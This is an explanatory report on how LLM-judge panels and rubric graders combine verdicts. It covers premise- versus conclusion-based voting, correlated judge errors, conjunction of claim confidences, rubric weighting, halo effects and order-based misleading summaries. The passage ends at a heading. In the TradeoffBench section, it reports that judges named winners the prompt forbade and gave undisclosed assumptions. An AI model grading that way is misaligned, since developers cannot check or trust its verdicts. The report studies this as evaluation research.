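In the earlier example, Judge C helped the conclusion-based panel reach the right verdict by wrongly rejecting the dose. Bovens and Rabinowicz distinguish verdicts that are right by such luck from verdicts that are right for the right reasons. A premise-based panel is right for the right reasons when the majority on each premise is right, and a conclusion-based panel is when a majority of its judges are each right about both premises.

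By this test, the premise-based procedure always does at least as well as the conclusion-based one. If a majority of judges are right about both premises, then a majority is right about P and a majority is right about Q. The reverse doesn't always hold, because different judges may make up the two majorities. In the worked example, the premise-based panel is right for the right reasons 61.5% of the time and the conclusion-based panel 48.5%, whichever premises are true. So luck accounts for 19 percentage points of the premise-based panel's 80.7% and 32 points of the conclusion-based panel's 80.9%. All of the luck occurs on unsafe answers, because a safe answer can pass only if the panel (under the premise-based procedure) or a majority of its members (under the conclusion-based one) gets both premises right.

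How much it matters if a panel reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons depends on what happens after the verdict. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, imagine a city council that rejects a new harbour because it thinks the project would be unprofitable. The harbour would have made money but damaged a marine reserve, so the decision was right and nobody needs to reopen it. They contrast this with an employer who rejects a job applicant on false grounds. The applicant can contest the decision even if they were unsuitable for the job.

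Like the council, a panel that only blocks unsafe answers before a patient sees them needs the right verdict more than the right reasons. If a developer uses the panel's findings to repair the chatbot, the reasons matter a great deal. If the panel mistakenly reports that the dose was wrong, the developer might change a correct dose and leave the interaction with warfarin in place.

*Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006), by Bovens and Rabinowicz, compared the premise-based procedure with a modified conclusion-based rule that adopts a full set of verdicts only if more than half the members hold exactly that set. When no set had such a majority, they counted the rule as wrong. Hartmann and Sprenger thought this comparison unfair and replaced the rule with one that always gives a result, by adopting whichever set has the most supporters. They still found the premise-based procedure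 the best way to get the whole set of judgments right. They concede that a public body may find it hard to use, because splitting a complex motion takes time and members may refuse to accept a conclusion that most of them voted against. The second difficulty disappears with LLM judges, since a program can derive the conclusion.

### What happens in larger panels

Under Condorcet's theorem, adding judges should make a panel more accurate, but for a conclusion-based panel judging safe answers, this holds only if its members' competence exceeds List's threshold of about 0.707. If their competence is between 0.5 and that threshold, the two procedures become almost certain to conflict as the panel grows, with the premise-based procedure correctly accepting the safe answer and the conclusion-based procedure rejecting it.

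The judges in the worked example fall just short of the threshold. A conclusion-based panel of these judges passes a safe answer 48.5% of the time with three members, about 42% with 101 and about 26% with 1,001. A premise-based panel of 101 almost never gets a safe answer wrong.

If at least one premise is false, both procedures become almost certain to reach the right verdict as the panel grows, and the conclusion-based one gets there faster. That is a limited advantage, because a large conclusion-based panel whose members have a competence of 0.6 rejects practically every answer, safe or unsafe.

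Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, showed that the two procedures are the ends of a scale. In between lie rules that give some weight to the votes on the conclusion. For *N* judges, let $a_j$ be the number who accept premise *j* and $c$ the number who accept the conclusion. The panel accepts the conclusion if and only if, for every premise,

$$(2a_j - N) + t\,(2c - N) > 0$$

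The first bracket is the margin of votes for the premise, and the second is the margin for the conclusion. The procedure is premise-based when the weight $t$ is zero and approaches the conclusion-based one as $t$ grows without limit. At $t = 1$, premises and conclusion count equally, and a large panel needs a competence of 0.618 to recognize a true conclusion, compared with 0.5 under the premise-based procedure and 0.707 under the conclusion-based one. On a panel of three with two premises, every weight gives the same results as one of these two procedures. When they conflict, the margin is always one vote for each premise and one vote against the conclusion, so a weight below 1 gives the premise-based result and a weight of 1 or more gives the conclusion-based result.

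They recommend giving the conclusion a low weight unless the panel is small and its members are barely competent. In such a panel, chance alone often produces a majority for each premise, so the premise-based procedure accepts the conclusion too often. They also compared the procedures with an ideal outside decision-maker who knows how competent the judges are and how often the premises are true. With eleven judges and premises that are true 70% of the time, the premise-based procedure came very close to that ideal.

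The recommendation also held when they penalized false acceptances more heavily than false rejections, but the two penalties they plotted were only one and a half times and twice as heavy. For their panel of eleven, with competence and the frequency of true premises both at 0.7, the conclusion-based procedure becomes the better choice once a false acceptance is about seven and a half times as bad as a false rejection. For a panel of three, the threshold is about two and a half times. The ratio could easily exceed either figure if a false acceptance causes a bleed in a patient on warfarin and a false rejection leads only to a needless "ask your pharmacist".

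*Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2012) models members who share the same goal and vote strategically to reach it. Premise-based voting then makes better use of the members' information in a group of any finite size, but the advantage is generally marginal in large groups. The apparent conflict with List's threshold arises because List's voters report their own conclusions, while a strategic voter can allow for how the others vote, for instance by accepting in doubtful cases if the group tends to reject too much. An LLM judge that grades alone and reports its own conclusion is closer to List's voter.

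Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters (2014), in *Judgment aggregation in search for the truth*, also study voters who want the group to be right, and look for rules that use all the voters' private information. In some but not all cases, the best rule accepts each issue if its share of "yes" votes exceeds a quota set for that issue. A majority vote on each premise is the special case with every quota at one-half. A developer who worries most about drug interactions could require more votes for Q than for P, which would reduce false acceptances while still using the panel's verdicts on the premises.

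### When judges make the same mistakes

The percentages in the worked example assume two kinds of independence, the first of which is between a single judge's verdicts on P and Q. List notes that if each judge is either right about both premises or wrong about both, the two procedures always agree. Three such judges with a competence of 0.7 would pass a safe answer 78.4% of the time under either procedure. Hartmann and colleagues simulated seven voters with correlated premises and found only modest effects after allowing for changes in how often the premises were true.

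The other kind is independence between judges, and the evidence on LLM panels is discouraging. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured it in nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the better explanation of a situation. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as correct.

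The study converts the correlation between judges' errors into an effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\varphi}}$$

A panel of $k$ judges counts as $k$ independent votes if the judges' errors are uncorrelated, but as only one vote if their errors are identical. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors, $\bar{\varphi}$, was 0.391, so nine judges counted as 2.18 votes. At that correlation, three judges count as 1.68 votes, and no panel can count as more than 2.6.

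To measure how much this reduced accuracy, the study simulated judges who had the same individual error patterns on easy, medium and hard items but voted independently. The last row comes from a separate test on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two chatbot responses.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
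| MNLI (does it follow?) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (does it follow?) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (better explanation) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (better response) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they seem. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Using judges from different companies barely helped. Errors were only slightly more correlated within model families than between them, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, the panel fell to 1.94 effective votes and its accuracy to 69.2%.

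Some of the answers counted as shared errors may be correct, because where 100 people disagree about what a sentence implies, the most common label isn't necessarily right. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 of the 100 agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

*SLMJury* supports the same conclusion on mathematics, science and general reasoning problems, which have clearer answers. It tested every three-member jury that could be formed from its five best small judges. When accuracy was already near 89%, voting added only 0.06 percentage points. If three judges were each 89% accurate and made their errors independently, their majority vote would be right 96.6% of the time. Accuracy fell in every configuration tested when the judges criticized each other's verdicts and revised their own.

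*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* suggests that better rules for combining votes recover little of what a panel loses when its judges are correlated. The stable alternatives to majority voting that it tested, including one that weighted judges by their measured accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. A method that used the correlations closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

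Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, had more success by modelling which pairs of judges tend to vote together and letting that pattern differ between true and false cases. Two judges that nearly always agree then count for less than two that seldom do. With six judges, their best model correctly labelled 90% of passages as relevant or irrelevant to a question, against 80% for a majority vote. It scored 79% against 69% at identifying toxic comments, and 68% against 60% at judging the accuracy of summaries. The model learned the voting patterns from 1,000 to 3,000 items without using their correct labels. The main comparison is with majority voting, so it doesn't show whether the improved panel beats its best member. Still, the results suggest that the claim that no aggregation method can help is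 too strong.

They also proved that Condorcet's result, that accuracy approaches certainty as judges are added, can fail when the judges' votes are correlated. In their model, each judge is right more often than not, but nearly all the judges vote wrongly together on some fraction of the positive cases. A method that assumes the votes are independent treats this agreement as overwhelming evidence, and keeps making the same share of mistakes however many judges are added.

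All these experiments asked judges one question per item, so none compares premise-based with conclusion-based voting. A simple model shows roughly how correlation affects that comparison. Suppose all three judges share one opinion on 39% of answers and judge independently on the rest. The correlation between two judges' errors on a premise is then 0.39, about what the nine-judge study measured on MNLI. Each judge is still right about each premise 70% of the time.

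| Premises actually true | Premise-based, independent | Conclusion-based, independent | Premise-based, correlated | Conclusion-based, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 61.5% | 48.5% | 56.6% | 48.7% |
| Exactly one | 83.1% | 88.6% | 81.5% | 84.9% |
| Neither | 95.3% | 97.7% | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Average over the four equally likely cases | 80.7% | 80.9% | 78.3% | 78.4% |

A single judge would average 74.5%, so correlation removes well over a third of what the panel gained by voting. It also brings the two procedures' results closer together, since they can't conflict when all the judges hold the same opinion. Large panels are no longer nearly certain to be right. In this model, even an enormous panel is right about a single premise only 88.3% of the time. List's threshold still holds in a weaker form, in which the chance of conflict on a safe answer tends to 61% instead of 100% as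 the panel grows.

The results that rest on logic alone still hold whatever the correlation, provided each judge follows the connection rule. A premise-based panel accepts every answer that a conclusion-based panel with the same opinions accepts, and it is right for the right reasons at least as often. The choice between false acceptances and false rejections therefore remains, although it affects fewer answers.

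Neither procedure protects against a fault that every judge overlooks. Suppose none of the three judges knows that ibuprofen and warfarin interact dangerously, so all accept Q. Each judge's verdict on R then matches its verdict on P. The dose is right and each judge recognizes this 70% of the time, so the panel passes the dangerous answer 78.4% of the time whether it votes on the premises or on the conclusion, compared with 70% for a single judge.

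## Why would a single grader disagree with itself?

A discursive dilemma requires a panel of judges, but a single LLM judge can also pass every claim in an answer and then fail the answer as a whole. It may be fairly sure of each claim without being sure that all of them are true. Its rubric may not specify how to combine the criteria. Its opinion of one part of the answer may also affect its verdicts on other parts or on the whole.

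### Twenty claims, each 95% certain

Suppose the chatbot's advice about ibuprofen and warfarin runs to 20 claims, and the judge is 95% sure that each one is true. Suppose also that the claims are independent, so that learning whether one is true would tell the judge nothing about the others. It makes sense for the judge to accept every claim. But the probability that all 20 are true is only

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

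so it also makes sense for the judge to conclude that the answer probably contains an error. With 13 claims of this kind, the answer is still slightly more likely than not to be free of errors (51%). With 14 it is not (49%).

If the judge is less sure, two premises are enough. A judge that is 70% sure the dose is right (P) and 70% sure the drugs don't clash (Q) should put the chance that both are true, and so that the answer is safe (R), at 49%. If it accepts whatever is more likely than not, it accepts P and Q but rejects R. A judge that derived R from its yes-or-no verdicts on P and Q would have to accept R, because the connection rule makes R true whenever P and Q both are.

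Philosophers have argued about this since the 1960s. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, described an author who believes every statement in a new book. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author writes in the preface that this one must contain some too. Each of these beliefs is reasonable, yet they can't all be true. Makinson tentatively answered that the example shows only that each belief is rational on its own, and that we can't infer from this that the whole set is rational. He admitted the awkward consequence that, to hold a rational set of beliefs, the author would have to change some of them, although there is nothing wrong with any single one.

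The lottery paradox, devised by the philosopher Henry Kyburg a few years earlier, has a similar structure. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Someone who accepts of each ticket that it will lose must also accept that no ticket will win, which they know is false.

Silva, in *The Lockean Thesis*, uses both paradoxes to test the idea that it is rational to believe something exactly when it is rational to be sufficiently confident of it. Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, used them to work out how belief relates to degrees of confidence. The paradoxes arise when this idea is combined with conjunction closure, the principle that if it is rational to believe each of two things, it is rational to believe both together. A common response, and Kyburg's own, is to give up that principle. Silva's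 example is 12 independent claims that are each 90% likely to be true. The chance that all 12 are true is only 28%, and it would be odd to believe something while knowing that it is much more likely to be false than true.

A pipeline that passes an answer because every claim in it passed relies on conjunction closure, the principle that if each claim is acceptable on its own, all of them together are too. If a pass is supposed to mean that the answer has no errors, the pipeline has to set a higher confidence threshold for each claim. To be 95% sure that 20 independent claims are all true, the judge must be about 99.7% sure of each.

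Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, returned to the problem and partly rehabilitated conjunction as a "lossy" rule. Adding up each claim's chance of error gives a simple upper limit on the loss, because the chance of at least one error is never greater than that sum. Twenty claims that each have a 0.1% chance of being false therefore have at most a 2% chance of containing an error, whether or not they are independent.

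High confidence may not be enough even for a single claim. Silva also discusses merely statistical evidence, which makes a claim likely without bearing on it more directly. If a judge knows that the chatbot gets 95% of its medical claims right, it could be 95% sure of each claim in the answer without checking any. A verifier that worked like this would pass the false claim about warfarin along with the true ones.

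Civil courts have a version of the same problem. Irvine's University of Chicago dissertation gives the example of a legal claim with two elements, each of which the plaintiff must show is more likely than not. If each element is 60% likely on independent evidence, both meet the standard, but the claim as a whole is only 36% likely. Schwartz and Sober argue in *The Conjunction Problem* that the conflict disappears if the plaintiff must prove each element and also show that the whole claim is more likely than not. A grading pipeline could do the same by requiring every claim to pass and then asking separately how likely it is that they are all true.

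*Conjunction of Evidence and Multivalent Logic* offers a different solution, arguing that findings of fact are partial truths rather than probabilities, and that a conjunction of partial truths is as likely as its least likely element. By that rule, 20 claims at 95% give 95% for the whole. The distinction is useful for LLM judges because their scores are often ambiguous. If 0.95 means the judge is 95% sure a claim is true, the doubts accumulate from claim to claim. If it means the claim is nearly accurate, say, with a date one day off, giving the whole answer the score of its lowest-scoring claim is at least sensible.

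### How dependence changes the figure

The 36% figure assumes that the claims are independent. If the judge knows only that each claim is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all 20 are true could be anywhere from 0% to 95%.

| How the 20 claims depend on each other | Chance that all are true |
|---|---|
| Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one | 0% |
| Independent | 36% |
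| Five groups of four, with each group entirely true or entirely false | 77% |
| All true or all false together | 95% |

The top row assumes that errors in the 20 claims are independent. The lower rows are probably closer to what chatbots do, since one misunderstanding can spoil several claims. A chatbot that has confused ibuprofen with another painkiller may get the dose, the side effects and the interactions all wrong. For a given error rate per claim, this clustering leaves more answers with no errors.

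In every row, the expected number of false claims per answer is one, so the average FActScore over many such answers would be 95%. But the share of error-free answers ranges from 0% to 95%, and a developer can't tell from an average of claim verdicts which of these situations applies.

### Rubrics that leave the aggregation rule open

A judge can be certain about every part and still reach different overall verdicts if nobody has fixed the rule for combining the parts. Suppose a judge scores two answers to the patient's question from 0 to 10 on three criteria. Answer A gives a precise dose in clear language but only a vague warning about other medicines. Answer B is decent on all three criteria.

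| | Dose | Interaction | Plain language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Answer B | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Which answer is better depends on the aggregation rule.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 8.0 | 7.0 | A |
| Every score must be at least 6 | Fail | Pass | B |
| Weights of 40%, 20% and 40% | 8.8 | 7.0 | A |
| Weights of 20%, 60% and 20% | 6.4 | 7.0 | B |

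Under a weighted average, A wins if the interaction carries less than half the weight, and B wins if it carries more. A rubric that lists the three criteria without weights allows either result. If a program averages the judge's scores and puts A ahead, but the same judge picks B when asked which answer is better overall, the judge may be giving the interaction more weight than the program does, in which case its scores and its overall choice are consistent.

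Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, speak of "silent value completion" when a judge picks a winner in such a case without declaring the extra assumption it needed. To find out whether a rubric supports a winner, they compare the two answers under every set of weights that the rubric permits. Let $x_k$ be A's score minus B's on criterion $k$, and let $W$ be the set of permitted weightings. The gap between the answers then lies in the interval

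$$\left[\;\min_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k,\;\; \max_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k\;\right]$$

The rubric supports A if the whole interval is above zero, B if the whole interval is below zero, and neither if it includes zero. In the example, if the interaction may carry anything from 20% to 60% of the weight, the gap runs from 1.8 points in A's favour to 0.6 in B's, so the rubric supports neither. If the rubric's writer narrowed the range to between 20% and 40%, A would win under every permitted weighting.

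### Do LLM judges notice that a rubric is silent?

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether LLM judges consider only what the rubric specifies. Its tasks are simple, such as adding numbers or converting units, and each answer is judged on five yes-or-no criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word.

In the main test, the judge receives a list showing, for each criterion, whether only A meets it, only B meets it, or the two are equal, so it doesn't have to assess the answers itself. Its instructions allow it to name a winner only if one answer is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer is better on some criterion, the judge must label the pair undetermined. It may not invent weights or go by the majority of the criteria.

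Six open-weight models, which anyone can download, took this test without step-by-step reasoning. They made no mistakes on the 2,566 pairs with a clear winner or on the 289 ties. On the 1,345 pairs in which the criteria conflicted, they still named a winner, at rates ranging from 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B).

Some of these choices depended only on the order of the answers. When the researchers swapped A and B, GLM-4-9B chose the same position in 766 conflicts, so it switched to the other answer. In 577 cases a model picked the same answer in both orders, and that answer was always ahead on more criteria. The models had followed the majority rule that the prompt forbade. When each answer was ahead on the same number of criteria, no model chose consistently.

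Reasoning almost eliminated these violations. The researchers gave three models every combination of results on the five criteria. With reasoning on, the models broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts. With reasoning off and the same length limit, they went back to following the majority in hundreds of cases.

However, reasoning can't supply a rule that the rubric lacks. GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, read the actual texts of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders. When the prompt stated the strict rule, the model named no winner in any of the 400 judgments. When the prompt left the trade-offs open, the model named a winner in 176 of the 400 (44%), and in 119 of those 176 it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. The two prompts also required different output formats, so the missing rule may not account for the whole change. Someone who asks which answer is better may well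 want the model to weigh the criteria, but they can't check a weighting the model doesn't disclose.

Pan and colleagues recommend that a judge score the criteria and a program apply the declared rule. This prevents a judge from breaking the rule, but it can't settle disagreements about the scores themselves.

### Whose scores go into the rule?

The same team showed how much those disagreements matter using human ratings and no LLM. In a dataset called MultiPref, four people compare each pair of chatbot answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and each also gives an overall preference. When the researchers applied the strict rule to a person's own ratings of the three criteria, the result conflicted with that person's overall preference in only 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average ratings of the other three people instead, the conflict rate rose to 28.8%. Using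 just one other person's ratings raised it by about as much, so averaging wasn't the cause.

These comparisons include only pairs for which the strict rule produced a winner from both sets of ratings. For those pairs, people's overall verdicts almost always fit their own ratings of the parts. So when a verdict derived from an LLM's criterion scores conflicts with a user's overall preference, a developer might blame the aggregation rule even though the LLM and the user actually disagree about the parts.

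LLM judges showed the same pattern. On 23 MultiPref pairs, all four people agreed on which answer, if either, was better on each of the three criteria, and different criteria favored different answers. GPT-6.1-sol, with the strict rule in its prompt, still named a winner in 16 of 45 judgments. It never broke the rule, because each time its own ratings put one answer ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none.

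Setting a range for each criterion's weight in advance settles a few more cases, but less reliably. In HUMAINE, another set of human comparisons, people rated four criteria and named an overall winner. The strict rule decided 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. Limiting each criterion to between 20% and 40% of the total weight raised this to 80.5%. The verdicts that depended on those limits contradicted the person's stated preference 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% when one answer was ahead without any trade-off.

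Pan and colleagues also tried to infer the weights of 80 MultiPref raters from up to four of each person's earlier verdicts. The extra decisions this produced were wrong 15.1% of the time. For two raters, no fixed set of weights fitted even those few verdicts. Some people evidently don't apply the same weights to every question, and there is no obvious reason they should, since safety matters more in advice about warfarin than in a request for a limerick.

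### When one verdict affects another

In a halo effect, a judge's impression of one quality affects its verdict on another. The psychologist Edward Thorndike documented this in human ratings in 1920. An overall impression can also affect the scores on individual criteria, as when a judge first decides that an answer is good and then finds that it meets each criterion. Such a judge will show little conflict between its criterion scores and its overall verdict, so close agreement between them isn't always a good sign.

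*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of LLM judges, points out that they often conflate separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how closely judges' overall verdicts followed their own criterion scores. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from chatbot users. For each pair of answers, the judge compared them on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion should count, and then gave an overall verdict, all in one reply. The researchers looked for the weights that best reproduced the overall verdicts:

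$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the overall verdict on comparison $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion $j$, $\beta_j$ is the weight of that criterion, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the verdict that the weighted scores don't explain. A more flexible version added squares and products of the scores, to allow for criteria that matter more in combination, but it explained only 2 to 4 percentage points more of the variation. The table shows how much variation this version left unexplained.

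| Judge | Variation in overall verdicts left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful because anyone can apply it to a new judge that gives both kinds of verdict.

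*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) goes too far in treating the unexplained variation as "implicit bias" from outside the rubric. The prompt told the judge to choose weights that suited each question, so even a judge that followed this instruction perfectly would have used different weights for a medical question and a poem, and no single set could have reproduced all its verdicts. Technical failures also contributed. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-32B gave no usable verdict in 13% to 17% of cases, which the researchers counted as "no preference" by default.

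Changing weights probably can't explain the whole gap, though. Feuer and colleagues found that the scores on most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93. If the scores on the same answer are nearly equal, shifting weight between criteria hardly changes the total. A halo effect would produce such high correlations, but they don't prove one, since a good answer is often good in several ways at once. When Feuer and colleagues had criteria scored in isolation, the scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the tested models stayed largely the same.

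### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

Rao and Callison-Burch ran a more direct comparison with three newer judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each judge made the same 5,003 decisions twice, on nine sets of graded work that included essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. The first time, it was given one criterion at a time, and eight days later it was given the whole rubric. The wording of the criteria did not change. To measure how much the verdicts vary by chance, the researchers also sent about a tenth of the whole-rubric requests a second time.

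| | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that differed between the two methods | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Verdicts that differed when the same whole-rubric request ran twice | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| Extra disagreement between methods, on the repeated items | 9.5 points | 3.5 points | 10.3 points |
| Cost of grading one criterion at a time, relative to the whole rubric | 1.82 times | 1.79 times | 1.23 times |

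More than half of the method's apparent effect is thus roughly the disagreement expected from asking the same question twice. The rest is too large to be chance, but a model update during the eight days could explain some of it.

The changes had little effect on accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch made 27 comparisons with human grades, one for each judge on each set. By their main test, two differences remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons, and both favoured the whole rubric. On essays by English learners, Luna's accuracy rose by 5.9 percentage points and Gemini's by 6.1. Both had marked the essays too harshly, and they became somewhat more lenient when they saw all the criteria together. Luna's accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. Luna also lost 5.3 points on a set of long answers to questions, which was significant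 after correction in only one of two tests. With the essays left out, both Luna and Gemini did slightly worse with the whole rubric, by margins that could easily be due to chance.

*Autorubric* recommends scoring criteria separately, partly to reduce halo effects. The comparison gives little reason to expect more accurate verdicts for the extra cost, but it doesn't show that halo effects are absent. A judge that grades one criterion at a time still reads the whole answer, so a favourable impression can influence every verdict. The human grades may contain halo effects too. In HelpSteer2, one of the nine sets, people's ratings of correctness correlated at 0.94 with their ratings of overall helpfulness. A judge that judged correctness by its general impression could agree with such ratings quite well.

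### Which of these conflicts are mistakes?

A judge can accept each of 20 claims and still doubt that all of them are true without making a mistake, because whether a particular claim is true and whether the whole set is free of errors are different questions. It would be a mistake to tell a patient that the advice contains no errors just because every claim in it passed.

The judge isn't at fault either when a conflict arises because the rubric doesn't say whether to average the premise scores or require every premise to hold. An average measures overall merit, while the second rule tests for a disqualifying flaw. If the prompt specifies the rule, as it did in TradeoffBench's main test, a judge that departs from it has made an error.

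Halo effects are errors whenever the task calls for separate verdicts. Verdicts that change when someone repeats the same request are also errors. An overall verdict that the judge's criterion scores don't explain is harder to classify. An irrelevant impression may have influenced the judge, or the judge may have detected a real fault that none of the criteria covers.

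## How can every claim be true and the answer still mislead?

Checking each claim and criterion separately misses some faults because they lie in how the claims fit together. "Anna had a stomach bleed and then stopped taking ibuprofen" describes a sensible precaution. "Anna stopped taking ibuprofen and then had a stomach bleed" makes the drug look protective. If a splitting model reduces each sentence to its two events, both sentences produce the same two claims. A grader given only those claims has to score both sentences the same, whether it averages the verdicts or requires every claim to be true.

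### What disappears in the split

Splitting an answer into claims can remove causation, reference, emphasis and qualification, as well as order. In each row below, the two texts can yield the same claims, but only the first is accurate.

| What disappears | Accurate text | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | Ben drank herbal tea. His cold cleared up in a week. | Ben's cold cleared up in a week because he drank herbal tea. |
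| Reference | One Dr Lee at the clinic is a surgeon. Another Dr Lee lost her licence. | Dr Lee, a surgeon at the clinic, lost her licence. |
| Emphasis | The old bridge is closed. It is the prettiest way into town. | The old bridge is the prettiest way into town. (A footnote mentions that it is closed.) |
| Qualification | The trial is free if you cancel within 30 days. | The trial is free, and you can cancel within 30 days. |

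A careful splitter could preserve some of these connections, for instance by listing "the tea cured the cold" as a separate claim. That works when the text states the connection, but often the reader infers it. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, give the example "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." In formal logic, "A and B" means the same as "B and A", but readers assume that the fight came first, and often that it led to the break-up. If John had decided before the fight, the sentence misleads them without containing a false claim.

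*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth. It adds that even a split that preserves truth might lose what the claim implies. Omission can also mislead. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), LLMs discussing the facts of a news article lost some of them along the way. When the lost facts were caveats, conditions or counterevidence, the rest could give a false picture even if much of the content survived.

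A summary can mislead even when every part of it is copied from the original article. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) examined programs that summarize an article by copying sentences or parts of sentences from it. People checked 1,600 summaries from 16 such programs and found at least one problem in 30.3%. One summary of an article about Mount Everest put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", although the climbers had died trying to climb the mountain.

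Most of the problems were less serious than that, confusing readers rather than misinforming them. In 15.4% of summaries, a word such as "he" or "that" had nothing clear to refer to, and in 10.7% a word such as "but" appeared without one of the two statements it was meant to connect. Pronouns that referred to the wrong thing (3.9%), false connections (1.1%) and other misleading selections (4.9%) were rarer.

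### True events in a false order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of stories that are false only in the order of their events. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. The false version has Amy go out with John first, so she seems to have provoked the violence.

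The researchers started with 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books, each paired with its source text. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, broke each summary into a chronological list of events, and a program shuffled the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new story from the shuffled list, one event at a time, instructed to treat each event as happening after everything already in the story.

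The degree of shuffling is the share of event pairs whose order is reversed. Ten events form 45 pairs, so a story that reverses nine of those pairs has a degree of 20%. In the "easy" stories, 80% to 90% of pairs are reversed, which makes the deception easiest to spot. In the "extreme" stories, 5% to 15% are. Two people checked 200 of the false stories. At every level of difficulty, they judged that the meaning had changed in at least 96% of the stories and that the events themselves were intact in at least 98%.

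The table shows how well several graders distinguished true summaries from false stories. Each figure is roughly the chance that a grader scores a random true summary above a random false story, so guessing would give 50%.

| Grader | Easy | Extreme | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore, which checks each sentence | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
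| Qwen3-32B, reading the whole text | 65.8% | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole text | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

FActScore did no better than chance, and a stronger verifier wouldn't help, because the claims it checks are true. The whole-text judges did better but still scored poorly. They are old models, and current ones may do much better. Style may also have affected the scores, since people wrote the true television recaps and GPT-4o-mini wrote all the false stories.

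DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own repair. It sorts claims into events and descriptions (such as "octopuses have three hearts"), checks each one, and then compares the order of the correct events in the story with their order in the source. The score is

$$\alpha \, S_E \, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

where $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of events and descriptions that are correct, $S_{EO}$ is 1 minus the degree of shuffling, and $\alpha$ is the share of claims that describe events. Suppose a story contains eight events and two descriptions, all true, but reverses 7 of the 28 pairs of events. FActScore gives it 100%. DoveScore gives it 0.8 × 1 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 80%.

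With the order check, GPT-4o-mini's average was almost 15 percentage points higher than with FActScore, but only one point higher than when the same model read the whole text. On the extreme stories, the order check did slightly worse than the whole-text reading. One reason may be that the formula barely penalizes a single reversal. If the story above reversed only one pair, it would still score about 97%, even though that reversal could shift the blame for an assault. DoveScore also checks only time, so a false "because" between two events in the right order doesn't lower the score.

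### Two people in one biography

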